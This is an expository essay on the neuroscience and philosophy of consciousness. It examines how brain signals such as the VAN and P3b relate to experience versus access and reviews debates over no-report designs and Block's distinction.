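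Illusions avoid part of this trade-off. When two beeps accompany a single flash, people sometimes see two flashes. *Neural correlates of consciousness in the sound-induced flash illusion* compared trials with and without the illusory second flash and found a VAN at about 250 to 305 ms. The stimuli were the same on both kinds of trial, so they can't explain the difference. But people can report an illusory flash as easily as a real one, so experience and access still changed together.

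### Pooling 117 studies

*The neural correlates of consciousness* (2026), a meta-analysis by Hutchinson, Pustejovsky, Pitts and colleagues, pooled results on the VAN and the P3b from 117 studies. It is a registered report, so reviewers assessed the plan before the researchers ran the analysis. The studies provided 377 effect sizes for the VAN and 259 for the P3b. An effect size expresses a difference on a common scale, so researchers can combine experiments that used different equipment and numbers of trials.

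The 377 effect sizes for the VAN came from at most 117 studies, so many studies must have contributed several. Results from the same participants tend to be wrong in the same direction, so they provide less information than the same number of results from separate experiments.

Pooling studies reduces random error but not errors that the studies share. Suppose that experience and attention each add 1 microvolt to the difference between seen and unseen trials, and that each study's estimate has a random error of 2 microvolts. Averaging 100 independent studies reduces the random error to 0.2 microvolts. The average will be close to 2 microvolts, but we can't tell from it that only half of that comes from experience.

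Hutchinson and colleagues also found signs of a VAN when they compared two sets of unseen trials. As in Koivisto and Grassini's 2016 experiment, the difference could come from unconscious processing or from experiences that people did not report.

The result is awkward for the VAN's proponents. In 2021, Dembski, Koch and Pitts could argue that no one had separated the VAN from consciousness. If the VAN can occur without experience, it is at least not a sufficient sign of consciousness. But to show that it occurred without experience, researchers would have to know that people experienced nothing on the unseen trials, which is disputed.

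### Three unknowns and two equations

An illustration with invented numbers shows why more data of the same kind won't separate experience from access. Suppose that a brain signal is the sum of three contributions:

signal = a·P + b·A + c·R

P is 1 if the person experiences the stimulus. A is 1 if the stimulus's content is available for reasoning, action and report. R is 1 if the person does the extra work of reporting a percept, such as holding it in mind and judging it. Each is otherwise 0. a, b and c are the amounts that experience, access and this extra work add to the signal.

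In an experiment with reports, P, A and R are all 1 on seen trials and 0 on unseen ones. Suppose the signal is 6 units larger on seen trials, so a + b + c = 6. Without reports, R is always 0. If the difference then falls to 2, a + b = 2 and c = 4. This gives the contribution of report, but a and b could be 2 and 0, 0 and 2, or 1 and 1. They could even be 5 and −3, since positive and negative voltages can cancel.

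Testing more people would make the 6 and the 2 more precise but wouldn't show how to divide the 2 between a and b. A different instrument would record a different signal, with its own a and b, and the same problem would remain. A trial on which P and A differ would solve it. If the person had the experience without access, the difference between the signal on that trial and the signal on a trial with neither would equal a. But someone would first have to establish that the person had the experience, which the person couldn't report at the time.

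The calculation also assumes that people experience nothing on unseen trials. If they do experience those stimuli but lack access to them, then P is 1 on both kinds of trial, and without report:

seen − unseen = (a + b) − a = b

The subtraction then removes the contribution of experience and leaves that of access, the opposite of what researchers intend when they use the VAN as a sign of experience. If people experience the stimulus on a proportion q of the unseen trials, the difference is (1 − q)a + b. With a = 2, b = 0 and q = 0.5, the difference is 1, half the true contribution of experience.

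This is a problem for anyone, including a defender of RPT, who claims both that the VAN marks experience and that inattentive people experience things they fail to notice. They have to give up one of these claims, at least for the experiment with hidden squares, where the wave resembling the VAN was absent when people missed the squares. If people experienced the squares anyway, that wave can't be a necessary sign of experience. The earlier negative wave, which occurred whether or not people noticed the squares, would be a better candidate. If the later wave marks experience, then people did not experience the squares they missed, and inattention can prevent experience as well as access.

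An equation for real signals would also need a term for attention, and removing the report may change the experience. Participants in Chen and colleagues' experiment matched unreported patches to a lower contrast than reported ones. If the unreported patches really looked fainter, some of the 4 units attributed to report would be due to experience.

In *A methodological dilemma for investigating consciousness empirically*, Schlicht argues that researchers' decisions about how consciousness relates to attention, access and report determine how they interpret the correlations they find. In the illustration, someone who defines consciousness as access will attribute the remaining 2 units to access, while someone who thinks experience comes first may attribute them to experience.

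Kirkeby-Hinrup, Stephens and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological issues in consciousness research*, call a similar problem "conceptual bleed". To use a voltage or a button press as evidence for or against a theory, researchers have to translate it into terms such as "perception" or "experience", which competing theories define differently. Kirkeby-Hinrup and colleagues cite a review covering 2007 to 2017 that found at least 29 theories of consciousness, each with its own working definition or conception of consciousness.

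### Thoughts that nobody asked for

Removing the report sets R to 0 only if people also stop the mental work that goes with reporting. Block objected in 2019 that they may not. A person counting green circles can still think "another penguin" when a drawing appears. Such thoughts occur on seen trials, so subtracting the unseen trials doesn't remove them.

Even occasional thoughts about a picture could change the average signal. If people think about the picture on one seen trial in five, and each thought adds 5 microvolts, the average across seen trials rises by 1 microvolt. A signal of that size could remain when people report nothing and still have nothing to do with seeing the picture.

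The objection is strongest against signals that persist without a report, such as the fcN2, the late split in responses to vowels and the activity of monkeys' prefrontal neurons. It is a weaker defense of the P3b, because if people did think about the unreported drawings, those thoughts evoked no detectable P3b either.

Kirkeby-Hinrup and colleagues count researchers' inability to control such thoughts among the critical points in the debate over no-report designs. They think these designs have so far done little to advance the dispute between supporters and critics of Block's distinction, but they hope newer versions will do better.

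Block's remedy is a "no-cognition" design, in which the percept changes in a way that gives people nothing to think about. He models it on a form of binocular rivalry developed by Jan Brascamp and colleagues. Each eye saw dots moving almost at random, and the two sets had the same colours and statistical properties, so perception could switch from one eye's dots to the other's without the person noticing. When perception switched, fMRI showed no additional frontal or parietal activity.

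Phillips (2018), in *The methodological puzzle of phenomenal consciousness*, points out that the analysis examined each small volume of the brain separately. It could therefore have missed a difference spread across many volumes, like the one that decoders found in the frontal lobe when people saw pictures without reporting them.

The remedy creates another problem, because people who can't notice the switch can't confirm that their experience changed. A workspace theorist could agree that the dots from one eye replaced those from the other in visual processing, but say that the person simply experienced moving dots throughout. Counting the switch as a change in experience requires assuming that experience can change without the person having access to the change.

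Preventing thought does not remove access in Block's original sense, because content can be available for use without being used. A no-cognition design could at best separate experience from the use of its content, and would leave open whether an experience has to be available for use.

### The starting cases have both or neither

In 2012, Block bet that researchers would settle within ten years whether experience requires access. Phillips explains why the question is hard to settle. Researchers have to start with cases they can agree are conscious or unconscious, which they identify by what people say or deliberately do. That behaviour is also evidence of access, so these cases appear to have both experience and access, or neither. In the illustration, P and A therefore always have the same value.

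The disputed claim, which Phillips calls the "access hypothesis", is that a state is conscious only if its content is directly available, without further processing, for a wide range of tasks such as reasoning, acting and reporting. A stronger version would require the person to use the content, and a weaker one would allow further processing to make it available. A letter that people can name only with a cue may satisfy the weaker version but not the standard one.

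Defenders of the access hypothesis can answer supposed counterexamples by accepting that the brain stored the information but denying that people experienced all of it, as Kouider and colleagues did in reply to the overflow argument. Phillips applies this to a memory experiment by Vandenbroucke and colleagues, who showed people an array of rectangles and asked how confident they were in their answers. People retained about ten rectangles with an early cue and just under six without one, and their confidence tracked their accuracy about equally well in both conditions. Vandenbroucke and colleagues inferred that people had experienced the additional rectangles. But they had measured confidence only for rectangles that the cue had already made available, so the result doesn't show what people experienced of the others.

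Opponents of the access hypothesis can use the same kind of answer. Sergent and colleagues argued that their late cue created an experience, because it mainly reduced the trials on which people said they had seen nothing. If the cue had only improved people's memory of a patch they had already experienced faintly, their visibility ratings should have risen from low to high, not from zero. Phillips replies that people may have to store a stimulus in an all-or-none way before they can report any visibility. In that case, people could experience a patch and still rate its visibility as zero.

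Comparing brain recordings can also miss part of what an experience requires. Philosophers distinguish the core NCC, which makes an experience the particular one it is, from the total NCC, which includes everything else in the brain that the experience needs. Suppose a frontal area is equally active whether a person sees leftward or rightward motion, and the person could see neither without that activity. The area belongs to the total NCC, but comparing the two percepts shows no difference there. Phillips therefore argues that rivalry experiments couldn't refute the access hypothesis even if they found no frontal activity specific to what people see.

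### Two groups of signals with two readings

Shea (2012), in *Methodological encounters with the phenomenal kind*, proposed a way to move beyond the starting cases. Researchers would use them to collect many possible signs of consciousness, then look for signs that tend to occur together because they have a common cause. If all the signs formed a single group, that would support the access hypothesis, while two groups would be some evidence against it. One of the two might then serve as a test for experience even in people who lacked access.

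Phillips doubts that researchers could agree on how to choose the starting cases. Some trust only people's reports of what they experience, while others count people as conscious of a stimulus if they can identify it better than chance. The two approaches could produce different sets of cases, and perhaps different numbers of groups.

Even if researchers found two groups, they would still have to decide what each represents. Shea takes one to be experience and the other to be access. But supporters of GNWT, who already distinguish preconscious from conscious information, could take the first group as signs of preconscious processing and the second as signs of a state that is both experienced and accessed.

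*Two stages of processing for visual awareness* reports a VAN and an fcN2 in the video-game experiment. RPT and GNWT can each accommodate both, so separating the waves more cleanly would not show which interpretation is right.

Phillips concludes that researchers don't know whether consciousness requires access and don't yet know how to find out. He doesn't claim that experiments can never answer the question.

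### Is experience without access testable?

Michael Cohen, who later worked on the masked drawings, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett made that stronger claim in *Consciousness cannot be separated from function* (2011). They imagined a patient whose colour areas keep working but are cut off from the rest of the brain. When shown a coloured apple, the patient says it has no colour. If local activity is enough for experience, the patient still experiences the colour. Nothing the patient says or does could confirm this, so Cohen and Dennett concluded that the idea of experience without access is unscientific.

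Block claims only that experience can occur without actual access, which is a weaker claim than the one his critics attack. In *Perceptual consciousness overflows cognitive access* (2011), he also argued that researchers can compare the rival explanations, because his opponents can explain the same results only by assuming unconscious representations that in some cases conflict with what other experiments have found about unconscious perception.

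Phillips thinks Cohen and Dennett's argument shows at most that no one can test for an experience that has no function at all. Cohen and Dennett count emotional reactions as functions that can provide evidence of consciousness. An experience might therefore affect a person's emotions without being available for reasoning or report. That would give researchers something to measure, although an emotional reaction could also come from unconscious processing.

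If no evidence could support experience without access, it is also unclear what evidence could support the view that experience always requires access. Phillips therefore thinks that both sides should be humble, and that the argument gives no reason to assume by default that experience requires access.

### One consciousness with two conditions

Mudrik and colleagues, including Pitts, propose to end the dispute by redefining P and A as two conditions that every conscious state must meet. The P condition is that the brain has organised information in a form that could give it a distinctive feel. The A condition is that other systems have access to this content, so that it can influence thought or behaviour at least minimally.

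On this view, researchers need not choose between early and late signals as the true correlate of consciousness. The view would also allow for a VAN on unseen trials, because the brain could have formed the content without giving other systems access to it.

Mudrik and colleagues compare the situation to the history of colour vision. One theory explained colour by three kinds of receptor, and its rival by opposed pairs of colours such as red and green. Each turned out to be right about a different stage of colour vision.

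Experience and access might also strengthen each other. For example, a clearer representation of a face might attract attention, which would make it clearer still. The two could then be hard to separate in recordings because each partly depends on the other, not only because researchers have used the wrong designs.

The proposal would also change which theories researchers test against each other. IIT and RPT mainly explain how the brain forms a content, while GNWT and higher-order theories mainly explain access. Mudrik and colleagues therefore suggest comparing GNWT with other accounts of access, and IIT with other accounts of content, instead of comparing GNWT with IIT, as the Cogitate experiments do.

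In a 2026 rejoinder, *In defense of a distinction*, Phillips objects that the proposal settles the main question by definition. Block's distinction can easily be restated in terms of conditions, because one can still ask whether a state could meet the condition for experience without meeting the condition for access. The important change is that Mudrik and colleagues redefine P, which for Block is actual experience, as content that could become an experience if the brain gave other systems access to it.

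Under the new definitions, experience without access is impossible, so RPT is wrong before anyone does an experiment. Phillips calls this imposing access "by conceptual fiat". Researchers who adopted the new terms would need another name for actual experience without access, even to deny that it occurs.

Phillips adds that the revised distinction isn't new, because the philosopher Uriah Kriegel already distinguishes what makes an experience the particular one it is from what makes it an experience at all. The core NCC corresponds to the first, and the rest of the total NCC to the second. Both distinctions are useful, but neither answers Block's question.

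Phillips's objection shows that a definition can't establish that experience requires access, but the proposal also relies on evidence. Mudrik and colleagues say that most no-report studies still link parts of prefrontal cortex, such as the inferior frontal cortex, to conscious vision, and they take this as a challenge to the view that sensory processing is sufficient. However, activity that accompanies an experience may not be necessary for it, and Block would suspect that people were still thinking about what they saw. Phillips's objection doesn't affect Mudrik and colleagues' advice to test accounts of access against each other, because that advice doesn't depend on the new definitions.

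### Whether experience is continuous

In *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (The Transmitter, 2026), the philosopher Francis Fallon and Pitts question a different assumption, the common-sense belief that waking life is a continuous stream of conscious contents. They blame this belief for the field's slow progress, which other researchers have blamed on shifting definitions, imprecise measurements or the subjective nature of experience. They suggest that experience may be more like ragtime, with its offbeat notes and uneven rhythms.

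If experience comes and goes in this way, a person might sometimes not experience a picture in plain view, or might experience it for only part of the time it is shown. Dehaene's explanation for the missing prefrontal response when a picture disappears depends on a similar idea.

Intermittent experience would also change the calculation of c in the illustration. The signal was 6 units with report and 2 without, which implied that report contributed 4. But suppose report contributes nothing, experience and access together contribute 6, and people who don't have to report see the stimulus on only a third of the trials. The average difference without report would again be 2.

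The results with masked drawings are open to this interpretation, because people might have noticed each drawing only once out of many appearances. A single P3b of 8 microvolts in 30 trials would add less than 0.3 microvolts to the average, and an effect that small could easily have gone undetected. It seems unlikely that people looking at the centre of the screen would miss nearly every appearance, but that judgement relies partly on the intuition that Fallon and Pitts question.

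The video-game experiment is harder to explain this way, because even pictures that players reported seeing evoked no P3b until the question came. Someone who still treats the P3b as a sign of experience could argue that the question made players conscious of a picture they had stored unconsciously until then. Sergent and colleagues' late cue may have done the same for faint patches.
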